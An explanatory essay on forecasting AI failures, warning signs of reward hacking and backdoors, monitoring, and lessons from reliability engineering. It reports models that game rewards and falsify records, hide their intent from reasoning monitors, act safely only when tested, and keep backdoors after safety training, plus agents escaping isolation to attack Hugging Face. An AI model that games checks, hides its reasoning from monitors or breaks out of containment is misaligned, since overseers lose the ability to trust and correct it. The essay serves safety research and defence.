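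Fitting a curve to known results is easier than forecasting new ones. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) fitted curves to emergent abilities but did not claim to predict them, and did not extend its predictions to models with 10 billion weights or more. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes such abilities as harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reported abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly.

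For safety, whether developers can forecast a change matters more than whether it is sudden. They can prepare for a steep change if they know where it will come. A smooth improvement can still surprise them if it lets a model complete a harmful task for the first time, as in the ten-word example.

### A separate exponent for each risk

One kind of failure can also become rarer as models grow while another becomes more common. Canale cites an experiment on a family of models that process images. As the models grew from 7 to 72 billion weights, the rate of reliance on shortcuts in language fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while the rate of a visual form of sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

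Canale therefore proposes a separate law for each risk r:

B_r(N) = a_r × N^(α_r)

N is the size of the model, and B is the computing needed to bring the failure down to a chosen rate. The law doesn't forecast how often the failure will occur. If α is below 1, B grows more slowly than the model. With α = 0.48, for example, a model ten times as large needs about three times as much computing to correct.

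Before running a pilot study, Canale registered its method and the rules for interpreting its results. Canale then trained a small add-on for each of seven Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, until the failure rate reached its target and stayed there at the next check. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears after a trigger phrase, in five models of up to 14 billion weights.

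| Risk | Exponent for computing cost | Range, allowing for all five analyses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers (truthfulness) | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Cost grows more slowly than size |
| Stated dispositions, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Cost grows more slowly than size |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
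| Backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | – | Undetermined |

Training on 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size when the trigger was known, but when it was unknown, the backdoor remained in four of the five models after 4,096 examples.

How often a failure occurred did not reliably predict how much effort it took to correct. As the untrained models grew, the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated view rose from 61% to 96%, but the effort needed to correct this did not clearly grow faster than model size.

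The two favourable results are weaker at the largest sizes. Without the models below 3 billion weights, the exponent for dispositions rises from 0.48 to 0.71. The estimated slope at 72 billion is 0.99, so the effort needed may be growing as fast as the model at that size. Truthfulness looked easy to correct partly because larger models started closer to the target of 10% false answers. When Canale instead measured the effort needed to halve each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57. Both favourable results held in a second family of models with up to 14 billion weights, although the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model.

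The sycophancy results show how much a single run can mislead. The only planned run at 72 billion weights needed far more training than expected from the smaller models. Canale then added two more runs, and both needed about as little as the models with 14 and 32 billion weights. A developer who could afford only one run at that size would not have known that the first result was unusual.

Canale also proves that fits to small models can be too optimistic. Suppose the cost of correction has one part that grows slowly and another that starts small but grows fast:

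cost = 10 × N^0.5 + 0.1 × N^1.5

with N in billions of weights. The cost is 10.1 at N = 1 and 34.8 at N = 10, so a single power law through those points has an exponent of 0.54. It predicts a cost of about 413 at N = 1,000, but the true cost is about 3,480. The same kind of error occurs with any sum of power laws that have positive coefficients and different exponents, because the fastest-growing part eventually dominates. The proof does not cover failures that level off or disappear in larger models. For those, a fit to small models can be too pessimistic.

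### When an effect changes direction

No single power law can describe a treatment that helps small models and harms large ones, because a × N^α has the same sign at every size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* may be an example. It reports a treatment that usually reduced reward hacking in smaller models but increased it at 70 billion weights. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute first trained models to misbehave, then used five methods to generate new training answers from each model's own output, and trained the model on those answers. But at 70 billion weights, the same methods reduced emergent misalignment in all ten runs.

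The reversal is a reason for caution, but it does not establish an effect of size. The ten runs on reward hacking combined five methods with two models and used one random seed, so they are much weaker evidence than ten independent trials. The larger models also trained at a lower learning rate and for more passes through the data. The experimenters call the result exploratory and suggest that larger models may cheat more coherently, so that training for consistency reinforces the cheating.

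The experimenters also had a theory that might have predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall. A method that selects the highest-scoring answers should increase misbehaviour if those answers are more likely to be bad, and reduce it if they are less likely. But in most cases bad answers were about equally common at every score. In one model with 70 billion weights, they made up between 47% and 56% of reward-hacking answers across the range of scores. The theory therefore implied little change, but the changes were often large. The experimenters concluded that training on a model's own output probably mattered more than how a method chose among its answers.

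### What engineers require of an accelerated test

Engineers also have to extrapolate when a product must last longer than any practical test. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a satellite whose makers may have eight months to test parts that must work for 10 or 15 years. They can test the parts under harsher conditions and extrapolate, for example with the Arrhenius law.

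As with the oven tests of electronic parts, the harsher conditions must not cause a different kind of failure. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two levels of current. At the harshest combination, 130°C and 40 milliamperes, a new failure mode appeared. Engineers left those results out of the final analysis because including them gave physically impossible estimates of life in normal use.

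Even when a test produces the right kind of failure, the estimate depends on the curve that engineers assume. In a test of springs, one assumption about how compression affects life implied that 10% would fail by 900 million cycles, while another implied that 10% would fail by 84 million. The first assumption fitted the data better, but the data could not rule out the second. The engineers also preferred the first because of their experience with the same failure in similar materials. Escobar and Meeker cite a specialist named Evans, who thought it reasonable to speed up ageing by a factor of ten but called much larger factors "figments of the imagination".

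Escobar and Meeker consider it very risky to predict how long a product will last from harsh tests meant to find its weaknesses. In one case, engineers made a costly effort to remove a failure that would never have occurred in normal use. AI developers run similar tests when they search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others by trying the wrong prompts.

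Forecasting a single model's rare answers comes closest to meeting the engineers' requirement, because the same network produces the answers in the test and in use. Using small models to forecast the failures of large ones is more like testing one alloy to predict the life of another. AI researchers have no agreed way to confirm that a small model and a large one cheat for the same reason.

Researchers can at least check a forecast by predicting the largest model's result from the smaller models and comparing it with the actual result. Canale did this with public data on text classifiers of 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights that were trained to resist attacks. The range predicted from the smaller classifiers included the largest one's actual result. This success supports a forecast for the next size up, but gives much less support to a forecast for a model a hundred times as large. The consistency-training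 researchers recommend retesting models at the size people will actually use.

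## Do AI systems show measurable warning signs before they fail?

Developers could manage without a precise forecast if an AI model showed a usable warning sign before it failed, as mechanics do when they inspect parts for cracks. The sign would have to appear early enough to act on and stand out from normal variation. It would also have to grow with the underlying problem, as crack length does, and still mean the same thing when the model or its training changes.

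Sensors on the *Titan* submersible recorded a change in the hull, but nobody had established what such a change meant for the next dive. To establish that for an AI model, researchers need prospective tests, in which they choose the signal and the alarm level first and then see whether failures follow. Retrospective tests, which start from a known failure and search earlier records for something that changed, can easily turn up coincidences. If researchers check 100 irrelevant measurements, and each has a 5% chance of shifting by luck just before the failure, they should expect about five false precursors.

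### Progress measures

The clearest case of an internal change long before a visible one comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add numbers on a kind of clock with 113 positions. (On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 gives 3.) The network soon memorised the 30% of all possible pairs of numbers it was trained on, but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed and sudden learning grokking.

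Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network did the sums. It turned each number into angles on a circle and combined the angles, using five frequencies. From this they built two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while a mechanism forms. For the first, they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output and measured the error. For the second, they removed only those five and measured the error on the training pairs. Removing them barely changes the error if the network has memorised the answers, but raises it if the network is starting to use the circular method.

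The second measure began to rise after about 1,400 passes, roughly 8,000 passes before the error on unseen pairs began to fall suddenly at about 9,400. But the test was retrospective, because the researchers needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to look for. They also acknowledge that they could not have used the measures to predict when the drop would come.

Some language models show a similar sequence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes a language model that formed structures for tracking grammar before it improved on a grammar test. Suppressing those structures delayed the improvement, which is evidence that they helped to cause it. But according to the survey, nearly all such demonstrations are retrospective, and nobody has shown that the numerical results on grokking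 apply to the training of large language models.

### Persona vectors

Developers can define some signals before training starts. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a trait such as flattery can correspond to a direction in the space of those numbers. Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, are directions of this kind, which a program finds automatically from a written description of the trait. In simplified form, the measurement is

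shift = (activity after training − activity before) · v

where v is the trait's direction, with a length of 1. Suppose there were only two numbers and v were (0.6, 0.8). A change of (0.6, 0.8) would give a shift of 1, while an equally large change of (0.8, −0.6) would give a shift of 0. KL divergence, by contrast, measures how far a model has moved but not towards what.

Barez and colleagues report that shifts along these vectors during fine-tuning correlate strongly with changes in the model's personality. Developers can compare training data with a vector before fine-tuning to flag whole datasets or single examples likely to produce the trait. The earlier study of persona features identified them by comparing models before and after fine-tuning, so it could not give a warning this early. However, a vector covers only a trait that somebody has thought to describe, so a developer worried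 about flattery might not have one for tampering with timers. A strong correlation also does not show how large a shift is dangerous.

### Signs of over-optimisation

Other signals are meant to show when training has begun to exploit the proxy reward. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, keeping mainly what matters to human preferences. They then measure how far a new answer lies from those the language model gave before it was optimised. For two unrelated directions, the squared distance is

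D² = (d₁/s₁)² + (d₂/s₂)²

where d is the answer's distance from the average in each direction and s is the normal spread. If the spreads are 3 and 0.5, an answer 3 units away in both directions has a D² of 1 + 36 = 37. Only 1% of normal answers would exceed 9.2, so this one is a clear outlier.

The method's warning signal is the share of answers beyond the 1% level. About 1% of normal answers also fall there, so a reading of 1% is no cause for alarm. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking consistently appeared as outliers. The method therefore detects hacking that has already begun, though perhaps early enough for a developer to stop training before it spreads. An older index from the same line of work, in *InfoRM* (2024), changed abruptly when outliers emerged. It worked only with InfoRM's own type of reward model, because outliers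 in other reward models were only weakly related to over-optimisation.

A simpler check is to compare the training score with a separate test. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account by developers of their own training runs, describes a run whose training score was about 0.50 at step 1,000, while its accuracy on the separate test had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302, which left about 300 steps to act. The developers thought the model's answers were being cut off, so they doubled the maximum length, but the collapse recurred at step 1,416. They then concluded that the reward was at fault.

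Researchers have also looked for warning signs inside the model. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares the main direction in which training had changed the weights by step 20 with the direction by step 80. The similarity was about 0.8 in a run without reward hacking and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with it. The comparison used runs whose outcomes were already known, and it doesn't show how often a harmless run would change direction as much.

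Beigi and colleagues trained a model on programming tests with loopholes and measured an ability that develops before sustained cheating. The model learns to judge whether its code is correct, to predict whether the tests will accept it, and to reason about cases where the two differ. Their score for this ability predicted when sustained cheating would begin and how severe it would be, even while visible cheating was rare. Suppressing the directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to this ability reduced cheating, so the ability probably helps cause it. The ability persisted when the researchers rewarded correct code and the open cheating stopped, so a developer who watched only behaviour would have thought the problem was gone.

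### Forecasting when hacking will take over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the onset of reward hacking before a training run begins. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. They found that a model that already hacks more often does not necessarily reach onset sooner.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of hacking by a constant factor:

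| Hacking rate at the start | Factor per step | Steps until half of attempts are hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.2% | 1.5 | 16 |
| 2% | 1.25 | 18 |

The model in the last row starts with ten times as much hacking as the one above it but takes longer to reach 50%. In the first row, the rate is only about 13% halfway through, so a developer who waited for hacking to become common would have little time left.

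SimHack estimates such effects from real training runs. For each programming problem, it tracks the chances that the model will solve it, hack it or do something else. It simulates a batch of attempts, updates the chances based on what the batch contained, and repeats. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, then predicted when hacking would begin under eight training plans for a model with 4 billion. The typical error was 11.3%, or about 23 steps if hacking actually began at step 200. Estimates from five actual runs of each plan had an error of 23.5%, probably because the onset varies too much between runs for five to give a reliable estimate.

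Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator without the results of the eight plans, though that alone does not make the test prospective. They also used the simulator to choose a safer order for the training problems, then ran the training to check. Hacking took 96.6% longer to become dominant. This is the best evidence here that a forecast can guide a decision before the failure occurs. But the simulator covers only two known loopholes and depends on a program that can already recognise their use, so it would not warn of a new one.

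### Monitoring a model while it answers

Training signals cannot show what a finished model is doing on a particular task. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tried to detect reward hacking as a model writes. They fine-tuned three models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, either on ordinary instructions or on examples of gaming a scoring rule. They used sparse autoencoders to break down the activity in each model's last four layers, and a classifier estimated the probability that each fragment of text came from the hacking version. The monitor flagged an answer if the average probability across its fragments reached 0.5.

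They then tested the monitor on versions trained on mixtures it had not seen, using GPT-4o's judgement of each answer as the standard. They scored the monitor with

F1 = 2C / (2C + A + M)

where C is the number of hacks caught, A the number of false alarms and M the number of hacks missed. A perfect monitor scores 1.

| Share of hacking examples in fine-tuning | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
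| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The scores are good, but Wilhelm and colleagues do not report a separate false-alarm rate, which matters a lot when failures are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest answers. If half of all answers are hacks, its F1 is 0.90. If one answer in 1,000 is a hack, the same monitor will produce 900 correct alarms and 99,900 false ones per million answers. The versions trained only on ordinary instructions scored a perfect 1.00, which is hard to interpret because F1 is calculated from correctly detected hacks, and a model that never hacks has none to detect.

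The monitor also learned to tell two fine-tuned versions of a model apart, so it may partly be detecting the effects of the fine-tuning rather than dishonesty in the answers.

The monitor gave little advance warning. The scores in the table are for direct answers, where it averaged over the whole text and so could not warn before the end. When the models first wrote out their reasoning, in roughly 64 to 512 tokens, the monitor could flag a problem before the final answer. The signal was strongest near the start of the reasoning in Llama but rose towards the end in Qwen, so an alarm tuned to one could come too late for the other. Wilhelm and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single set of hacking tasks and that larger models need testing.

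### Reading the model's reasoning

Written reasoning is easier for people to inspect than internal activity. A monitor can read an agent's plan to alter a test before the agent carries it out, which gives perhaps a few steps of warning. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, describe an experiment with coding agents by Bowen Baker and others. Monitors that read the agents' reasoning caught more hacking than monitors that saw only their actions, and weaker models could sometimes monitor stronger ones.

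But a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produces its action. Models can leave out relevant reasoning or give a misleading account of it. When Baker's team included the monitor's score in the training reward, models learned to hide their intentions when writing out their reasoning, so the monitor's readings improved even though the models kept hacking.

### Changes too fast to catch

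A warning sign is of little use if it appears and turns into a failure between two inspections. Barez and colleagues describe a change in language models that took place between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, when the models learned to find an earlier occurrence of a phrase in the text and predict the same continuation. The overall training error showed only a small bump. A developer who saved a version every billion tokens would have caught the change in progress, but one who saved a version every five billion could have missed it.

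A sudden change in an AI system's behaviour may have gradual warning signs. In controlled experiments, many parts of a network changed slowly and their combined effect produced a sudden jump. But it is hard to know which parts to measure before the jump happens. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who found sudden drops in true reward as networks grew, proposed detecting such changes by comparing a system's actions with those of a trusted one. This can catch a new behaviour even when its cause is unknown, but only after the system has started to act differently.

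### Evident and hidden failures

In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, Joe Rogero applies a distinction from his old job assessing risks at ExxonMobil, between evident and hidden failures. (MIRI is a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligent AI.) An evident failure is noticeable in normal operation, like a flat tyre on the road, while a hidden failure is not, like a flat spare in the boot. Hidden failures often affect equipment needed only in an emergency, such as a refinery valve that may be stuck open for months before someone has to shut off the fuel to a malfunctioning furnace.

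Rogero argues that AI training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. Developers may test whether a model deceives them by putting it in a simulated situation where it could gain by doing so. If it does deceive them, they have learned something useful. If they then train it to pass such tests, it may pass because it has become more honest, or because it has become better at recognising tests or at deceiving without getting caught.

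The experiment with coding agents supports the claim that training can hide a fault instead of removing it, since the agents' hacking became harder to see while it continued. It doesn't show how often this happens. Miao and colleagues also use the distance in their outlier measure as a penalty during training. The penalty may well reduce hacking, but it also trains the model to keep the distance small, so a low reading afterwards is weaker evidence that the model isn't hacking than it would be without the penalty. Inspecting metal doesn't have this problem, because cracks don't adapt to the instruments used to detect them.

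### Keeping a signal honest

The obvious remedy is to keep some signals out of training. Wang and colleagues argue that if a monitor is used only on finished models, training does not teach them to game it. They call internal monitoring during reasoning an "unmaskable diagnostic signal". That claim goes well beyond the evidence from Wilhelm and colleagues, whose models were never trained against the monitor and had no reason to evade it.

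A warning signal kept out of the training reward may still become less reliable if developers use it to choose between models. Suppose a monitor never gives false alarms and catches 90% of bad models. If nine in ten retrained versions are bad, and the developer keeps retraining until the monitor raises no alarm, the version that passes will be bad about 47% of the time. This process selects for bad models that the monitor misses, even though no model was trained on the signal. Developers could use one set of monitors during development and keep another for a single check at the end.

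Another approach is to reward honesty separately from the task. Wang and colleagues describe a method in which the model reports on its own conduct after finishing a task and is rewarded for honesty whatever its reward for the task, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it. They also describe training a model, before it learns from rewards, to acknowledge misleading cues that influence its answers, which greatly reduced undetected hacking. Both methods still require someone to recognise an honest report during training.

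Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In an experiment cited in the same survey, telling a model that a scenario had no real consequences did not change how often it complied with harmful requests, but altering the internal activity associated with recognising a test raised misbehaviour by up to 20 percentage points. A model may therefore pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

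### A possible inspection schedule

Barez and colleagues set out a procedure for training: monitor a chosen quantity, define its acceptable range in advance, intervene if it leaves that range, and test again afterwards. They found no published system that carries out all four steps at scale. Developers could nevertheless assemble a schedule from methods that researchers have tried separately:

| When | What to check | What to do after an alarm |
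|---|---|---|
| Before training | Examples that would strengthen a known bad trait; simulated onset of known hacks | Remove examples or change the training plan |
| At frequent saved versions | Training score against separate tests; internal measures | Return to an earlier version and correct the cause |
| Before release | Monitors that played no part in development | Delay release and investigate |
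| During use | Internal activity, written reasoning and actions | Pause the task and ask a person to review it |
| After any change to the weights | The monitors' own rates of missed failures and false alarms | Adjust the monitors before relying on them |

Developers can restore an earlier version of an AI system, which aircraft mechanics cannot do with a cracked part. This works only if the saved version predates the fault, and repeating the same training would probably produce the fault again unless developers changed the data or the reward.

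The threshold for an alarm should depend on how much harm a false alarm or a missed warning would do. During training, a false alarm may waste a few hours of computing, but a missed warning could spoil the whole run, so developers can use a sensitive alarm. After deployment, people would soon ignore an alarm that interrupted one in ten of the tasks the system was doing honestly.

Developers also need to know how often their inspections miss a fault. The nearest equivalent of a test specimen with a known crack is a model that researchers have trained to have a hidden objective and to deny it. According to Wang and colleagues, human auditors have uncovered such objectives using tools that examine the model's internal activity. AI agents given similar tools struggled to combine the results into an explanation, and often did worse than automated attacks that used only the model's text. A planted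 fault may be easier to find than one that arises on its own, so the detection rate from these trials could be too high.

The time between checks is the hardest thing to set. Engineers calculate it from how long a crack takes to grow from the smallest size inspectors can find to the size at which the part breaks, but nobody has measured a comparable interval that holds across AI models. In the fine-tuning experiments on emergent misalignment, the last safe version came as early as step 8 of 40, so a developer checking every ten steps could have missed it. For now, developers would have to base the interval on the fastest harmful change they have seen in similar training, and shorten it whenever they change the model, the data or the reward.

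## Is knowledge of mechanisms necessary for safety?

An inspection schedule based on past training runs is only as good as the resemblance between those runs and the next one. Some researchers think that for advanced AI the resemblance will be too weak, and that developers need to know how their systems work. Their argument has four premises:

1. A test gives evidence only about conditions like the ones tested.
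2. The most dangerous uses of advanced AI will differ from anything developers can safely test.
3. Only a well-tested model of why a system works or fails justifies carrying test results over to such different conditions.
4. Nobody has such a model of advanced AI.

If all four are true, nobody can have good reason to be confident that advanced AI will be safe in those uses. It might turn out to be safe, but its developers could not know that beforehand.

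### What a clean test shows

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, gives the example of a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. Even if it passes 120 tests, any untested entry could still be wrong. A program that uses long multiplication and passes the same tests deserves much more trust, because mathematicians can prove that the method works for all whole numbers. The tests are then needed only to catch programming errors.

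A random test can support conclusions about cases it didn't include, so Worden goes too far in concluding that passing a test shows only that a neural network passed that test. If testers pick 120 table entries at random and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that less than about 2.5% of the table is wrong. But that figure doesn't help a user whose numbers all come from one part of the table where errors are concentrated.

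A model can also be trained to behave differently in tests and in deployment. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to behave safely in tests but harmfully when the input contained signs of deployment. Standard safety training did not remove the harmful behaviour. Tests without those signs would not have revealed it, however many the researchers ran.

### The statistical limit of testing

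Tests cannot easily establish a very low failure rate, even when they match real use perfectly. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours reasonable. Their reason is that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

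If a system fails at a constant rate λ per hour, its chance of running for T hours without failure is e^(−λT). To rule out a given rate with 95% confidence, testers need a failure-free run so long that this chance falls to 5%:

T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For one failure in a billion hours, T is about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testers would wait for a failure. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years. They found an exception for systems that seldom have to act. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait with a single copy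 is about 16 months.

AI developers can run many more copies of a system than aircraft makers can. A million copies would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. However, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) warns that once computers make very long simulated tests practical, doubts about the test itself become more important. The simulation may be unrealistic, or the program that checks the answers may be wrong. The agents in OpenAI's hacking tests even falsified some of their own records.

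Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence an engineer can gain from testing alone. If someone starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, its chance of running for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. To claim higher reliability, the engineer needs other grounds for confidence. In other branches of engineering, these include well-understood theory, generous safety margins, simple designs and small changes to proven products.

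The third premise is therefore too strong, since confidence can come from sources other than a model. But these alternatives also require some knowledge. An engineer can add a margin only after identifying the stress that matters, and one product's record is useful for judging the next only if the two are similar. Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of stress or of similarity for software.

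### Byrnes and Achiam

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields. In 2022 he proposed hundreds of pages of specifications, setting out how a system should behave in each area of use and what errors would be acceptable. Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, replies that these practices are essential but that nobody knows how to apply them to AGI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can.)

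Byrnes's former colleagues at an engineering firm built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test it for heat and radiation on the ground, but not in the place where it would operate, and it worked the first time. Byrnes explains that in this kind of engineering, besides checking whether a device passes a test, engineers compare many measurements with their models' predictions, because a mismatch may reveal something they left out. He thinks AGI will need the same treatment because such systems will have to behave well the first time they have a chance to seize power permanently, and no one can try out that situation beforehand.

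The probe's engineers also knew exactly what the component had to do. Byrnes contrasts this with an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have given Bezos instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AI doing comparable work would use methods that nobody has thought of yet, so its developers could not list the correct action for every situation and count departures from the list as failures.

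Developers might instead specify only what the AI must not do. Byrnes answers that a capable system would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. If the system reliably followed the spirit of the list, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages of prohibitions.

This answer is persuasive for broad aims such as avoiding harm, but weaker for specific hazards. The rule "Make no payment without a named person's approval" is precise enough to test and to enforce with separate software, even if nobody can say how the AI should run the business. A commenter on the post pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for their current models and keep extending them. Byrnes expects a useful specification for AGI to concern its motives more than its actions, and he admits he does not know how to write one.

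### Drugs with unknown mechanisms

Doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't explain how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. Clinical trials can show that a drug helps more people than it harms even when no one knows why.

Trials work because future patients resemble the people in the trial. They have the same organs and take similar doses, and human biology changes very slowly. Medicine avoids the argument's second premise by keeping use close to the tested conditions. It has no general method for predicting what a drug will do outside them. Aspirin had been in use for decades when researchers linked it, in the early 1980s, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from infections such as flu. Doctors stopped giving aspirin to most children and the illness became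 much rarer, although nobody fully understood the connection.

People can remove a danger without knowing its mechanism, but in this case some children had to fall ill first. Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case.

### Narrow tasks and gradual release

AI developers could follow medicine's example and test a system on the job it will do. Another reader of Byrnes's post suggested aiming for 99.99% success on narrow tasks. By the formula above, showing that a system meets this target would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for a short task. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably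 not in every case.

Byrnes compares this plan to testing cars on a warm, dry indoor track before people drive them fast in cold rain. The comparison is fair for an AI that will run a company, but some systems are used only in conditions like those they were tested in. A program that sorts one clinic's X-rays can be tested on that clinic's X-rays, as long as someone notices when the clinic buys a new scanner. The second premise need not hold for such systems, but it is much harder to reject for an AI that people buy because it can handle new situations.

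Gradual release is meant to make each new situation only slightly different from the last, and to let developers correct faults while they are small. Littlewood and Strigini accept that conventional products can become extremely reliable through small improvements if each version stays in use long enough to build up a record. But they found diminishing returns in software. In one command and control system, almost twelve times as much testing increased the estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold. A correction can also introduce a new fault.

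A good record with earlier models gives only moderate confidence in the next. Suppose ten successive models have all proved safe, and each model has the same unknown chance of being safe. Someone who started with no opinion about that chance should now put it at 11 in 12, or about 92%. That estimate is too high if the eleventh model can do something dangerous that the others could not.

Byrnes objects that gradual testing doesn't help when the final step is the dangerous one. If a large nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, he writes, exploding one a tenth as powerful and then one a fifth as powerful does not make the full-sized test safe. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb used calculations to address that fear. Gradual release works well for failures that people can detect and reverse, such as faulty code or bad advice, but Byrnes's objection still applies to a failure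 that removes people's ability to correct it.

### Containing the hazard

Nancy Leveson developed a way of managing safety that does not depend on perfect components. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies it to AI. A central lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An unreliable part may be harmless if something else keeps the system out of dangerous states, and reliable parts can still cause an accident together.

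Dobbe discusses a 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's vision system could not recognise the crossing truck. The US National Transportation Safety Board also criticised a design that let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe suggests that Tesla could have improved the vision system or restricted it to situations where its mistakes would not be dangerous. Restricting the system doesn't require knowing why the network missed the truck.

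Containment can also make it practical to confirm a very low accident rate by testing. Suppose an AI controlling a chemical plant causes dangerous pressure less than once in 1,000 hours, and a relief valve fails less than once in every 10,000 times it should open. If the failures are independent, an accident will happen less than once in 10 million hours. Confirming this by running the whole plant would take about 30 million hours without an accident. Testing the parts separately would take about 3,000 hours for the AI and 30,000 trials for the valve, at 95% confidence for each.

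The valve works regardless of what the AI does, but a software barrier may not. An AI agent can look for a way around the barrier, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped their isolation and attacked Hugging Face. Engineers then can't multiply the AI's failure rate by the barrier's, because the two failures aren't independent.

Containment also needs a model, though of a different thing. Dobbe explains that any controller, human or automatic, must be able to observe and act on the process it controls, and must have a model of how that process behaves. For a chemical plant, physics and chemistry provide that model. Worden points out that an AI's actions can also harm people through society, so a guard would have to predict social consequences as well. Predicting which of a chatbot's answers will damage a marriage or an election is much harder than deciding what pressure should open a valve.

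Containment thus gets around the fourth premise when engineers understand the hazard and its surroundings well enough to control them without a theory of the AI. This works well for a pump or a payment system, but is much less convincing for an AI whose job is to persuade people, write software or run an organisation.

### What safety engineers would accept

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on their experience with aircraft and other critical systems. (Assurance means showing, with evidence and argument, that a system is safe enough to use.) They largely accept the third premise. They argue that random testing and deliberate attacks on AI models give very low confidence, and that evaluators need theories to justify the step "from something measured to something useful".

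Another recommendation is to put simple guards around AI components. Operators can keep a nuclear reactor safe by monitoring a few quantities, such as flow, temperature and pressure, without measuring every detail of the core. Some dangers can be ruled out with even less knowledge. A civil reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core does not contain enough of the right material. This argument is stronger than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely, and it doesn't require a full model of the reactor. Similarly, an AI with no connection to a bank's payment system cannot directly use that system to steal money, whatever its goals.

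Knowing how a component works is not sufficient for safety either. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because of a failure to check that its software met its safety requirements. The requirements themselves were at fault, as in the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not properly dealt with the failure of a single sensor. An AI company that fully understood how its model works could still set the wrong safety requirements.

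### A physics of deep learning?

Worden argues that the fourth premise will always be true. He reasons that a theory of a large network would have to list billions of weights, so the only way to use it would be to run the network. But physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, believe that a similar science of neural networks, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging.

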